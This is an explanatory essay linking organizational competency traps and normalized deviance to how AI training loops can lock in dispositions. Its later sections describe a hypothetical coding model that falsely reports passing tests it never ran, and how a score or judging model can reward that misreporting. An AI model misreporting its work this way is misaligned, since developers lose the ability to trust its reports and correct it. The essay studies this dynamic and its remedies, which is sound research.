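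Experiments that aren't allowed to contradict the code fail because the false beliefs that do lasting damage are the ones everybody has stopped questioning. With fast copying in a static world, this rule allowed only about one in 150 attempted experiments. Unrestricted guessing also leads people to throw away right answers, and in the static world too much of it reduced learning.

Besides variety, an organization also needs a good way to choose whose beliefs to learn from. When Rodan's organizations picked the code's advisers by length of service alone, they learned nothing. In a changing world, learning fell steeply as soon as the organization admitted advisers who knew no more than the code. Rodan left tests of these predictions in real organizations to later work.

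### When it is hard to tell who is right

In March's model, the organization always correctly identifies its better-informed members, which real organizations often can't do. *Cautious Exploitation* removes this certainty by making results depend partly on luck. In its simulation, slow changes of opinion and no deliberate exploration worked best. In a version without luck, fast changes of opinion and a moderate amount of deliberate exploration worked best, and organizations that always chose their current favourite stopped at the first option that was better than average.

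Organizations in Rodan's simulation recognize at once that a lucky guesser knows more. In the noisy simulation, an organization may drop a good idea after a bad result, so extra ideas are worth less. This difference probably explains why random guessing looks so much better in Rodan's simulation than deliberate exploration does in the noisy one.

Slow learning helps in both simulations, but for different reasons. In March's, it keeps people different from each other for longer. In *Cautious Exploitation*, there is only one learner, and learning slowly stops a single unlucky result from changing its mind. Slow learning also lowers earnings surprisingly little when the world changes. In a version with ten options, shocks arrived in 32% of periods, and each shock gave every option an even chance of getting a new value. Organizations that moved their opinions a tenth of the way after each result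 earned about 31% less than the best possible. Those that moved three tenths of the way, the ideal speed under these conditions, still earned about 30% less.

### The resemblance to a line of AI models

None of these simulations contains a language model, so how they apply to AI can only be inferred from similarities in structure. When a model trains on its own filtered answers, the model corresponds to the code, its answers correspond to the members, and the filter corresponds to the rule that picks which members the code learns from. If the answers become too similar, even a perfect filter has no better ones to select, much as March's organization eventually has no members who know more than the code.

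March's members become identical, whereas a language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it may occasionally produce an answer that goes against its habits. This is a little like Rodan's unrestricted guessing. How much protection it gives depends on how much of the randomness survives training. If the chance of an honest report of failure falls to one in a million, a loop that samples a few thousand answers will almost never produce one.

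The selection also differs, because March's simulation ranks people by how much they actually know, while a training loop ranks answers by a measured score. If false reports of passed tests score well, more varied answers may only help the loop find more convincing false reports. The organizations that started with too many wrong beliefs suggest a further risk for any loop that treats the majority view among a model's own answers as correct. A bad answer that the model moderately favors at first could become nearly universal within a few rounds, and training more slowly to preserve variety would not necessarily help.

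The equivalent of turnover would be material from outside the loop, such as new text by people or answers from a model with a different training history. March's warning about recruits who resemble the code would apply here. For example, the pages in FineWeb-Edu come largely from outside the loop, but a language model's ratings helped determine which ones were included.

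## How well established is lock-in in real organizations?

Researchers can use models to show how sensible learning might trap an organization, but not how often it does. To show that a real organization is locked in, they need evidence that a better routine was available at the time, that switching would have been worthwhile, and that the organization's own learning stood in the way. Experimenters can build the better routine into the task, but researchers who study firms mostly have to infer from later events that one existed. The evidence is therefore less conclusive the closer the setting is to a real organization.

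### Pairs of card players

The most controlled evidence comes from Target the Two, a card game that Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan devised to watch routines form in the laboratory. It uses the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Two players hold one card each. Of the other four, one lies on a "target", one lies face up nearby and two lie face down. The players take turns swapping their card for one on the table, and the hand ends when the two of hearts reaches the target. One player, the colour keeper, may swap with the target only if both cards have the same suit, and the other, the number keeper, only if both have the same number. They can't talk or see each other's cards, and every move costs the pair money.

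If the four of clubs starts on the target, the pair can finish by two routes. On the clubs route, the colour keeper puts the two of clubs on the target and the number keeper replaces it with the two of hearts. On the hearts route, the number keeper puts the four of hearts on the target and the colour keeper replaces it with the two of hearts. Which route is quicker depends on where the cards are.

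Egidi and Narduzzo (1997), in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, gave 30 pairs of students 15 hands that were easier by the clubs route, and another 30 pairs 15 hands that were easier by the hearts route. All 60 pairs then played the same 27 hands. Both routes needed the same number of moves over those hands as a whole, yet each group kept favouring the route it had learned first. Ten pairs used a single route throughout.

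So early experience shaped later behaviour, but *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior* (Bonini and Egidi, 1999) reports that the ten pairs did better than the pairs who used both routes. A player with a fixed route has less to watch for, and the partner can tell what each move means. For example, the colour keeper could swap for the face-up card either to pick up the two of clubs for the clubs route or to leave the four of hearts where the number keeper can reach it. A partner who considers both routes can't tell which reason is behind the swap.

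Bonini and Egidi also ran a version with "trap hands", in which the familiar route leads to a dead end. In one of them, the target holds a heart, the number keeper already has the two of hearts, and the two of clubs lies face up. A colour keeper who is used to the clubs route takes the two of clubs, but can't put it on a heart. The number keeper keeps the two of hearts and waits. The pair can still finish, but only by undoing some of its moves.

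Nine of the 23 pairs who had learned the clubs route well (39%) fell into this trap, and ten of the 21 pairs who had learned the hearts route well (48%) fell into the corresponding one. Some players would presumably have made the same moves without training, so these figures probably overstate the training's effect.

In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) had one person play both roles, so the difficulty of changing routes without talking to a partner could not explain why a player kept one. They recruited 480 people at an Italian folk festival and offered €50 to the best player in each group of 20. The first 16 hands all favoured one route, and the next 16 were a random mix. A player who always took the quicker route would have used the trained one in about half of the later hands. Among players who reached the second part, 19% of those trained on the clubs route and 35%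 of those trained on the hearts route used their trained route in at least three quarters of those hands.

The most practised players were the most likely to persist. Going by the published percentages, 26 of the 46 players who had mastered the trained route stuck to it, compared with 62 of the other 286 who reached the second part. This fits the competency trap, but people who like repetition would tend both to master the route and to stick to it, even if practice had no effect on persistence.

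Among the players who had mastered their route, those who stuck to it averaged 28 seconds a hand, compared with 37 for those who varied. The persistent players needed slightly more moves per hand (6.2 against 5.9), though the difference could be due to chance. Speed rarely decided who won the prize, because about half the players finished all 32 hands, and the prize then went to the one with the fewest moves per hand. Attanasi and colleagues conclude that sticking to a route lowered a player's overall chance of winning.

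Habits in this game can also outlast the incentives that formed them. In *Do Incentives Affect Routinized Behavior?*, Patelli ran an experiment with 320 students. Some pairs shared their winnings equally, while in others whoever finished the hand got 80% of the winnings in the early hands. The early hands favoured the hearts route, which the colour keeper finishes. Number keepers retaliated by blocking hands or finishing them the slow way, and the pairs with unequal shares left 12% of the early hands unfinished, against 1% for the others. Pairs with unequal shares used the hearts route 63% of the time, compared with 92% for pairs with equal shares.

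From hand 16 onwards every pair shared equally, but pairs with a history of unequal shares still used the hearts route in only 50% of the later hands, compared with 75% for the others. The difference stayed fairly constant to the end. The first group had tried both routes early on but hadn't learned when to use each, and neither group played efficiently. If AI training resembles this at all, correcting a faulty score would not necessarily remove the habits it had produced. But the students had only 27 hands to change their habits, while a training run can include millions of examples.

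### The first months with a new technology

*Windows of Opportunity* (Tyre and Orlikowski, 1994) tracks the introduction of new production technologies in three manufacturing and service organizations. Users explored and modified a new technology for a short time after it arrived, then got used to it and largely stopped. They often left problems unsolved, and those problems became part of how the organization worked. Later changes came in bursts, after something had gone wrong or users had discovered a new possibility.

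This pattern conflicts with the usual picture of learning as steady improvement. Tyre and Orlikowski point out in *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, a summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, that most of the evidence for steady improvement comes from whole firms or factories. A factory that keeps introducing new machines can improve smoothly even if people stop improving each machine after a few months. The learning curve for aircraft production also combines many tasks, so it is compatible with a great deal of lock-in in individual routines.

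Users who fix the most important problems first will have less reason to make changes later, so a drop in changes isn't enough to establish a trap. The unsolved problems are better evidence, though some of them may have been easier to live with than to fix. The later bursts of change show that these organizations left their settled routines when something disturbed them, so they were locked in only between disturbances.

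### Changing what the founders chose

Founders make choices about employment before a firm has much experience. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley for *Labor Pains* (2001). They classified each firm's employment model by how its leaders thought about hiring, motivating and supervising people. For example, one founder might look for brilliant people and leave them alone, while another might want staff who felt like members of a family.

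When leaders changed the model, more employees left, and firms with higher turnover later performed worse. The departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff, which Baron and his colleagues interpret as disenchantment among people who had joined a different kind of company. An early choice can therefore persist because some of a firm's competence depends on people who like the way it works, and changing its routines can drive them out.

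But the study measures the harm from changing a routine, so it doesn't show whether keeping one is harmful. If changing the model does damage a firm, many firms that keep an imperfect model are right to do so. Struggling firms are also more likely to change how they manage people, and their difficulties could drive staff away even without the change. The researchers could adjust for conditions they had measured, but couldn't assign firms to change or stay the same.

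### Success, confidence and failure

The US government deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, which exposed firms that had worked under controlled fares and routes to open competition. Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith used these events in *The Paradox of Success* (2000) to study whether success makes firms slow to change. Firms that had done better before deregulation changed their strategies less afterwards, and firms that changed less tended to see their performance decline.

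Falling profits among formerly successful firms are weak evidence by themselves. Part of any exceptional result is luck, so the best performers in one period tend to be closer to average in the next (regression to the mean). Audia and his colleagues therefore added an experiment in which participants ran a simulated business whose environment changed radically. Again, the more successful participants kept their strategy longer and performed worse as a result. They were more satisfied with their results and more confident in their strategy, and they asked critics for less information. They also set themselves higher goals. This complicates the idea that rising aspirations rescue an organization from a trap, because a high target prompts people to search for a new strategy only if they doubt that their present one can reach it.

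Bank mergers provide a more direct test of overconfidence. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argues that experience increases both competence and confidence, and that confidence can grow faster, especially when it is hard to tell how well a past decision turned out. He gives the example of Banc One, an American bank with long experience of moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. In one acquisition, it tried to do this while the acquired bank was already halfway through changing systems, and a long period of instability followed.

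Zollo studied a sample of US bank mergers and found that the next merger performed worse when managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful. He notes that regression to the mean could explain part of this, as could managers searching harder for improvements after disappointing mergers. He therefore gives more weight to his finding that the negative relationship grew stronger as a bank made more acquisitions. Luck should matter less when managers are judging from many mergers than from one or two. The relationship was weaker in banks with more varied experience and in banks that systematically wrote down what they had learned.

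Zollo calls this a confidence trap to distinguish it from a competency trap. The managers' mistake was to apply what they knew too readily, and they may have had no better routine to practise. A firm can fall into both traps at once, but correcting its overconfidence would not give it the practice it needs with a better routine.

William Barnett's research covers much larger populations and includes the firms that failed. With Morten Hansen, he compared the failure rates of Illinois banks that had faced different amounts of competition. Competition forces a bank to improve, which puts pressure on its rivals to improve, and their improvement puts pressure back on the bank. Barnett and Hansen expected recent experience of competing this way to help a bank and experience from the distant past to hurt it, because the bank would still be using lessons from conditions that no longer existed. The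 failure rates supported both predictions.

Old lessons that had merely become useless would not have affected survival, so the harm suggests that banks were still acting on them. But Barnett and Hansen inferred the trap from failure rates and didn't observe which routines the banks used. Banks with a long history of competition may also have differed from the others in ways the statistical model didn't control for.

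*The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* (Barnett and Pontikes, 2008), a study of computer makers, found that firms that had survived a lot of competition were more likely to enter new markets, and more likely to fail when they did. Barnett and Pontikes argue that these firms had become well suited to one market and badly suited to change, while their managers took survival as proof that they could succeed anywhere. Measuring lock-in by counting new ventures would therefore miss this problem.

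### Quality programmes and patents

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman looked for evidence that exploitation crowds out exploration in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002). Process management means documenting how work is done, measuring it and removing variation. Benner and Tushman followed photography and paint firms over 20 years. They measured each firm's adoption of process management by its certificates under ISO 9000, an international quality standard, and its innovation by its patents. Patents that built on knowledge the firm had used before counted as exploitation, and those that drew on knowledge new to the firm counted as exploration.

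In both industries, firms with more process management produced more patents that built on the firm's existing knowledge, both in number and as a share of all their patents. The effect is plausible because process management is designed to reduce variety, and March's simulation shows what can happen when variety runs out.

Exploitation's larger share doesn't necessarily mean that firms explored less. If a firm goes from ten familiar and ten unfamiliar patents to twenty familiar and ten unfamiliar ones, exploitation's share rises from a half to two thirds, even though the firm explores as much as before. Firms also choose when to seek certification, and those that had already decided to concentrate on established products may have sought it sooner. And patents can't show whether the firms would have earned more from a different mix. That is easy to believe in photography, where digital technology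 was replacing film, but less obvious in paint.

### The keyboard dispute

Management scholars often treat such cases as path dependence. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes a three-stage process in which self-reinforcing mechanisms narrow an organization's choices until it is likely to be locked in. Schreyögg and Sydow trace the theory to the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur, who studied technologies competing in a market. The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard, which economists have argued about for decades.

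David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) describes how the QWERTY keyboard layout, which dates from the 1870s, became the standard. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak keyboard's greater speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that was true, offices that kept QWERTY were giving up a large saving.

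Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's comparison, and evidence that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in it. They preferred a trial that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Ten typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed about 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than a matching group on the standard keyboard. Supporters of the Dvorak keyboard have accused Strong of bias, so neither trial settles the matter, but other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the keyboard's advantage at only a few percent.

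Suppose the Dvorak keyboard's true advantage is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, roughly what Strong's typists needed. A typist would then recover those hours after 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work. Switching makes sense for a professional typist with a long career ahead, but not for an office whose typists usually leave within a year or a manager who types for half an hour a day. Most people could sensibly keep the standard keyboard even if Dvorak's is better.

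Liebowitz and Margolis generalized the argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), where they distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

| Degree | What happened | An office choosing software |
|---|---|---|
| First | History determined the outcome, but nothing better was lost | It picks one of two equally good programs and keeps it |
| Second | The choice was reasonable given what people knew, but they later regret it | It learns years later that the other program had more potential, when switching would cost more than it gains |
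| Third | People could have known of a better option and achieved it at a net gain, but didn't | It keeps the old program although the figures available to it show that switching would pay |

Only the third degree involves a mistake that someone could have corrected at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such mistakes are rare, because anyone who notices one can profit from correcting it. For example, the maker of a better keyboard could lend out machines, pay for training and recover the money from later sales.

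David replied in later essays that path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on its history. Whether the outcome is also inefficient is a separate question, and path dependence matters to historians either way. He also objected to making remediability the test of inefficiency. Once everyone has invested in a standard, abandoning it may cost more than it gains, so the standard counts as efficient under that test even if another would have served everyone better from the start. For David, the important decisions come early, when a small intervention could still change the outcome but people know least about which outcome to favor.

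Arthur's defence is that adopters have no reason to put up with a poor early version of a technology for the sake of strangers. In his 1989 model of competing technologies, each adopter improves a technology for those who come later but considers only the immediate benefit, so the market can settle on the technology with less potential even though every adopter chooses sensibly. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that an owner who expects to profit later does have a reason to pay early adopters. Their argument holds for a patented product with a rich sponsor, but it is weaker when nobody owns the technology or when investors can't see its potential.

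For organizations, the argument about ownership supports the sceptics. A firm that trains its staff on a better program keeps most of the gains, and its managers can order everyone to switch on the same day. It doesn't have to wait for thousands of strangers to switch first, as typists do. If a firm still keeps an inferior routine, its managers probably can't see the better one's potential, will have left before it brings gains, or can't afford the transition. A market standard such as the keyboard is therefore weak evidence about organizations, whichever side is right about Dvorak.

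### Was the old routine really worse?

Liebowitz and Margolis's question applies to the field studies too. Bonini and Egidi knew that the familiar route was worse in the trap hands because they had arranged the cards. Researchers who study the airline industry don't have that control. People Express grew quickly after deregulation with a new low-fare strategy, but its owners had to sell it to a rival in 1986, five years after its first flight. A successful airline that declined to copy such newcomers in 1980 might have been trapped by its own success, or it might have been prudent. The eventual success of some other new strategy doesn't show which explanation is right.

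Survivorship bias adds to the difficulty. Suppose 100 firms adopt a new routine, and 40 fail while the 60 survivors earn 12 each. Another 100 firms keep the old routine, and 10 fail while the other 90 earn 10 each. Among surviving firms, the new routine looks better, by 12 to 10. If the failed firms count as zero, the old routine is better, by an average of 9 to 7.2. Denrell made this point about management research in a 2003 article on the undersampling of failure. The bias can also hide lock-in, since a firm that keeps a failing routine until it goes bankrupt disappears from the sample too. Barnett's work is valuable partly because it measures failure as an outcome.

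A firm might also know that another routine is better and still be right to keep its current one, as in the earlier example of routines A and B. To judge this, a researcher would have to know how long the firm expects to use the routine and whether the firm can survive the transition. None of these field studies measures both.

However, even if staying is the right choice today, the firm may have become stuck through a series of short-sighted choices while switching was still cheap. A researcher who also examines those earlier choices may find a costly error, provided that someone could have recognized the better routine's potential at the time.

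### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People go on favouring the first workable routine they learn | Strong | Several experiments in which the groups differed only in their early hands |
| They sometimes do so when it is worse for the task at hand | Fairly strong | About four in ten well-trained pairs fell into trap hands, but the losses were small |
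| Users modify a new technology mainly in its first months | Moderate | Close observation, but of only three organizations |
| Success makes firms persist after conditions change | Moderate | Two industries and a matching experiment, though surviving computer makers moved into new markets more often |
| Abandoning a founding model is disruptive | Moderate | A direct study of young firms, which chose for themselves whether to change |
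| Process management shifts innovation towards the familiar | Moderate | The same association in two industries, with no proof that it hurt the firms |
| Firms often keep routines for years that they could have replaced at a net gain | Weak | Field researchers seldom know what the alternative would have earned, or what switching would have cost |

The last claim is what "competency trap" usually means, and it has the least direct support. Researchers could test it better by studying cases in which an event outside a firm's control, such as a new law or a broken supply line, forces the firm to use another routine long enough to become good at it. If most firms kept the new routine once they were free to go back, and did better with it even after counting the cost of the change, they had probably been trapped. The sceptics' view would be better supported if most went back.

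## Can a trap that fixes methods also fix aims?

An office that keeps using an inferior program still has its original aim of producing finished documents at low cost. The program does badly by that standard, so a long enough trial of the better one should persuade everybody to switch. Misalignment, by contrast, is a fault in the standard itself. A coding model that falsely reports passing tests may score very well, and honest reports might score lower however much the model practised them.

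The main objection to the comparison is that competency traps lock in only methods, not aims. If so, they could explain why a model keeps clumsy ways of working, but not why it keeps acting against its developers' intentions. The objection is weaker if methods can turn into aims, and organizational researchers have described several ways this might happen.

### From means to ends

People acquire a taste for opera or baseball as they learn to follow it, and Levinthal and March argue that the growing competence shapes the taste. They think the same happens with technologies. If an office's staff have come to like the old program, they no longer keep it only because it seems faster, so proof that the new one is faster may not change their minds. Levinthal and March support their argument with everyday examples but no measurements. They also observe that managers associated with a success rise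 to positions of power and tend to stay there after the success has faded. Newcomers may therefore work for people who built their careers on the old method.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) and called it the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs predictable officials, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. In time the officials come to value obedience for its own sake, and apply the rules even where this defeats the rules' purpose. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Richard Byrd's Antarctic expedition. American officials refused him citizenship because the voyage had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent it on an American ship and at an American base. Merton thought new officials learn this attitude from a career structure that rewards conformity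 with salary increases, promotion by seniority and a pension. He left open how far bureaucracies also attract people who already like rules.

Levitt and March add an explanation based on memory. People use a detailed procedure far more often than the general policy behind it, so the procedure comes to mind more easily. They also cite research showing that most police recruits learn the ways other officers act and think, even when those ways differ substantially from what drew them to the job. Such training is less reliable when many newcomers arrive at once, or when they belong to a profession with strong norms of its own.

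### How a flaw became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission blamed managers, and the public came to believe that they had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought so too. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and changed her mind after reading the records. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, reports that NASA's managers had followed every launch decision rule and attributes the disaster to conformity.

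The standard for an acceptable joint had changed. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a shuttle first came back with damage, they concluded that a second O-ring would back up the first, and accepted the risk. Vaughan considers this the critical decision because it set a precedent. Each safe return made slightly worse damage easier to accept, and she calls the result the normalization of deviance. By mid-1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight, which engineers took as a sign that they understood the joint.

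The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Several of them had approved earlier flights with damaged O-rings. They had no test data on how cold affected the seals, although the worst damage so far had followed three unusually cold nights a year earlier. Nobody had rushed to collect data because such cold seemed unlikely to return and the damage had already been judged tolerable. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), managers then asked the engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, instead of asking for the usual proof that it was safe. NASA had stopped looking for the evidence that could have changed its mind, much as an office never gets enough practice with a better program.

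But everyone at NASA still wanted the crew to return safely. Vaughan describes staff whose stomachs tightened as the countdown ended, and NASA had halted launches over other faults. The case shows people adjusting the working standard they used to judge whether they were meeting their aim, until the standard fitted the results they were getting. It doesn't show a method replacing an aim. Adjusting the standard may be the closer parallel for AI, since developers also judge their models by working standards such as test suites and scoring rubrics.

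In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how the new standard reaches people who weren't there when it formed. Some newcomers take over the work without questioning it. Others object at first, then go along once they learn the reasoning and hear that "this is the way we do it here".

In 2003, 87 missions after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven when foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA's leaders had changed since Challenger, so the recurrence suggests that the tendency belonged to the organization and not to particular people. But it doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History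 of Spaceflight* (2006) points out. Studying disasters also can't show how many organizations accept similar flaws and either come to no harm or correct them in time.

### When the conduct does break rules

Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed a theory of normalized corruption in 2003. Aizawa summarizes it as three processes in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*. Corrupt acts that begin with leaders become routine (institutionalization), the people involved find ways to see them as acceptable (rationalization), and the group draws in newcomers who would otherwise have recognized the acts as corrupt (socialization).

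The theory is meant to explain why many employees knowingly cooperated in frauds such as those at Enron and WorldCom, even though they were, as *Business as usual* puts it, "upstanding community members, givers to charity, and caring parents". Rationalization lets such people keep their values while acting against them at work. As at NASA, it isn't clear that anyone's deeper aims changed, but the harm is the same either way.

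Jenkins and Delbridge extended the theory by studying a firm whose employees accepted lying as part of the job. Lying had been central to the firm's commercial success since its founding, so the firm had not become deceptive gradually through a series of small exceptions. It wasn't in a competency trap either, because lying worked by the firm's own commercial standard.

### A model's aims come from training too

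Methods and aims are harder to separate in a language model than in a firm, because the same adjustments to the model's weights produce both its skills and its dispositions. A firm's owners don't acquire their wish for profit by practising with a program. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a simplified agent that learns the balance between two aims.

The agent repeatedly meets a situation in which completing its task conflicts with a rule of conduct. It remembers how often its environment has rewarded each choice. After $n$ encounters, $k$ of which rewarded completing the task, it breaks the rule to complete the task with probability

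$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent its initial leanings towards the task and the rule. With enough experience, this probability approaches the share of encounters in which the environment rewards the task. Brennan and his colleagues point out that a badly designed environment teaches bad conduct just as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct.

Suppose the agent starts with equal leanings ($\alpha = \beta = 1$) and its environment rewards the rule 100 times in a row. It then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. The agent breaks the rule half the time only after 100 encounters there, although an evaluator who checks one decision per encounter will probably have seen a violation by the twelfth. Likewise, a bad disposition rewarded 100 times needs 100 corrections before the agent acts on it only half the time. An agent with a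 shorter memory, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, reverses its leaning within seven encounters however long its earlier training lasted.

In this model, an aim can persist much as a method does, but it never locks in, because the agent always finds out which choice the environment rewarded, even if it made the other one. A language model gets similar information from fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, but not from reinforcement learning, which scores only the answers the model gives. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, but they don't claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

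### What the disposition does to the score

Whether a competency trap can hold a disposition in place depends on how the disposition affects the measured score. Take the coding model that reports passing tests without having run them. The honest alternative is to run the tests and report any failures, which takes some skill. Suppose its developers would value a false report at 2 points, an honest report from an unpractised model at 4 and one from a practised model at 8. These are the intended values. The measured score could look quite different, depending on how the developers set it up:

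| | False report | Honest report, unpractised | Honest report, practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Measured score if false reports cost points in the long run | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Measured score if they make no difference | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Measured score if they earn points | 9 | 3 | 8 |

False reports might cost points if the score came from hidden tests of the finished code. A model that checks its work would eventually deliver better code and score 8, but at first the checking takes time and finds little, so honest reports score 3 and false ones score 5. Training therefore favours false reports. This is a true competency trap, because false reporting is inferior to practised honest reporting by the measured score as well as by the intended value. If each round of practice closes a tenth of the gap between 3 and 8, honest reports will score higher after five rounds,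 but only if the model keeps making them until then.

If nobody scores the reports and the tasks are so easy that the code passes anyway, training would favour neither false reports nor honest ones. Suppose that 30% of the model's answers contain false reports at the start, and that each new version reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on. The expected share stays at 30%, but with 1,000 answers per round, chance will typically move the actual share by about five percentage points over ten rounds. Over thousands of rounds, it would drift until the reports were all false or all honest. The probability that they end up all false is 30%, the same as the starting share.

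Levitt and March describe a similar problem in organizations, which they call superstitious learning. When times are so good, or targets so low, that almost anything succeeds, an organization credits its success to whatever it happens to be doing. Its early, fairly arbitrary actions then determine which routines it becomes committed to. A training loop could do the same if it reinforced every answer that scored above a fixed threshold. If it instead compared answers with one another, it would reinforce none of them when their scores were equal.

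If a second model read the reports and gave credit for the passes they claimed, a false report would score 9 and the best honest report would score 8. The model would then already have the best available behaviour by the measured score, so there would be no trap. It would be locked in only when judged by the intended value, on which it gets 2 and could get 8. The firm that Jenkins and Delbridge studied seems to have been in this position.

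Developers can't tell from today's scores whether false reports would still outscore honest ones after the model had practised honest reporting. An unpractised honest report loses either way, by 5 to 3 if honest reports would score higher with practice and by 9 to 3 if they wouldn't. To find out, developers would have to let the model practise honest reports for a while and see what it scores.

### Why the usual remedies can backfire

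Exploration can work if false reports lower the model's score and the model tries honest ones for long enough. But if false reports don't affect the score, exploration is useless because every honest report will also get 5.

Exploration does harm when false reports earn points. Suppose a model starts out honest, making a false report in one answer in 10,000. A training loop that scores 1,000 answers per round will find a false report about once in ten rounds. If the developers encourage variety until false reports appear in one answer in 500, the loop will find about two per round, and training will reinforce them.

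The effect of raising the target also depends on how the answers score. A target of 6 rules out false reports that score 5 and can lead the model to honest ones that eventually score 8. If every answer scores 5, none can meet that target, and the model searches in vain, as Levitt and March expect of an organization that fails whatever it does. If false reports score 9, a target of 8.5 rules out even the best honest reports, which score 8.

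Developers could also require honest reports for a time. This ends a competency trap. It can also help when honest and false reports score the same, but for a different reason. The requirement changes the mix of reports from which later rounds start, and nothing in the score pushes the mix back. The developers have to know which kind of report they want, since they can't learn this from the score. When a false report scores 9 and an honest one 8, the improvement lasts only as long as the requirement.

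Suppose the developers correct the score for a false report, cutting it from 9 to 4. If the model is still practised at honest reporting, an honest report can score 8, and training will soon remove the false reports. But if it has lost that practice through a long run of false reports, an honest report scores only 3 and a false one still scores higher. The faulty score created the disposition, and lack of practice now preserves it, so a trap that normally fixes methods could also fix something that works like an aim. The developers would need to correct the score first and then require honest reports for about three rounds, by which time these would score more than 4. If they required honest reports before correcting the score, the practice would be wasted.

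This sequence is a deduction from made-up numbers. The closest human evidence is Patelli's card game, in which pairs with a history of unequal pay kept playing differently after the pay became equal. Experiments on models are needed to test whether a model's honest reporting deteriorates from disuse.

### Does a model in training meet the conditions?

A competency trap needs four conditions: a routine improves with use, current results guide the choice between routines, the alternatives fall out of use, and returning to them is hard.

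Reinforcement learning clearly meets the condition about current results, because it doesn't account for the reward an answer might earn after more practice. The people who run the training can account for that if they think of it.

Improvement with use is less certain. Finding failures in code is a skill, so honest reports may well get better with practice. But many good dispositions take little skill. A model needs no practice to admit that it has not run the tests, and if the score favours that admission, a few trials should be enough to establish the habit. General progress in coding could also improve honest reports, which would leave less for a competency trap to explain.

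Whether alternatives disappear depends on how training weighs old experience against new. In the model that Brennan and his colleagues analyse, after 100 encounters that rewarded one choice, an agent that gives every encounter equal weight still makes the other choice about 1% of the time. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each result makes it about once in 75,000 times. A loop that samples a few thousand answers would probably find the alternative only in the first agent.

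AI training is least likely to meet the condition of costly return. Ford had to shut down its factory for a considerable time to move from the Model T to the Model A, an example that Levinthal and March use. An AI developer can copy a model, train the copy to report honestly while the original keeps working, and then compare the two. If the trial fails, the developer deletes the copy and has lost some computing time. Developers can also restore an earlier checkpoint. A firm can't copy itself or restore an earlier version of itself. The weeks of slow work that discourage an office from switching programs need not discourage an AI developer.

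But developers will restore a checkpoint only if they know that something is wrong, and they have to find one from before the disposition formed. They also lose whatever the model has learned since then, so the later they notice, the more they lose. Restoring the weights doesn't undo the model's other contributions to the loop. If it has graded answers or helped choose pretraining data, those grades and choices remain in use until somebody replaces them.

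A restored model will also learn the same disposition again if the score still rewards it. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, rewrote its procedures and began to track anomalies systematically. But it was still under pressure to meet ambitious schedules on a limited budget, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damaged O-rings.

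## Do AI self-improvement loops stop exploring?

A competency trap forms only if the alternatives fall out of use. Researchers can measure this directly in a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every choice it might make. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate those probabilities on a few choices, often early in training. Researchers disagree about how much this limits later improvement, and developers can slow the concentration using methods that firms don't have.

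### How rewarded answers crowd out their rivals

Most of the evidence comes from training in which a program marks each answer to a maths or coding problem right or wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

A model might usually solve a type of problem by a familiar method but try another one 20% of the time. In a group of eight answers, the other method has an 83% chance of appearing at least once. If it fails mostly because the model has had little practice with it, training makes it rarer. When the model uses it only 1% of the time, it appears in about 8% of groups, and at 0.1% it appears in fewer than one group in a hundred. The model then gets almost no practice with the method, even if practice might have made it work well.

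Researchers track this narrowing with policy entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next word fragments:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th fragment, and researchers average $H$ over many positions in many answers. Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69. A 90:10 split gives 0.33, and a 99:1 split gives 0.06. The effective number of options, $e^H$, falls from 2 to 1.4 to 1.06 in these cases.

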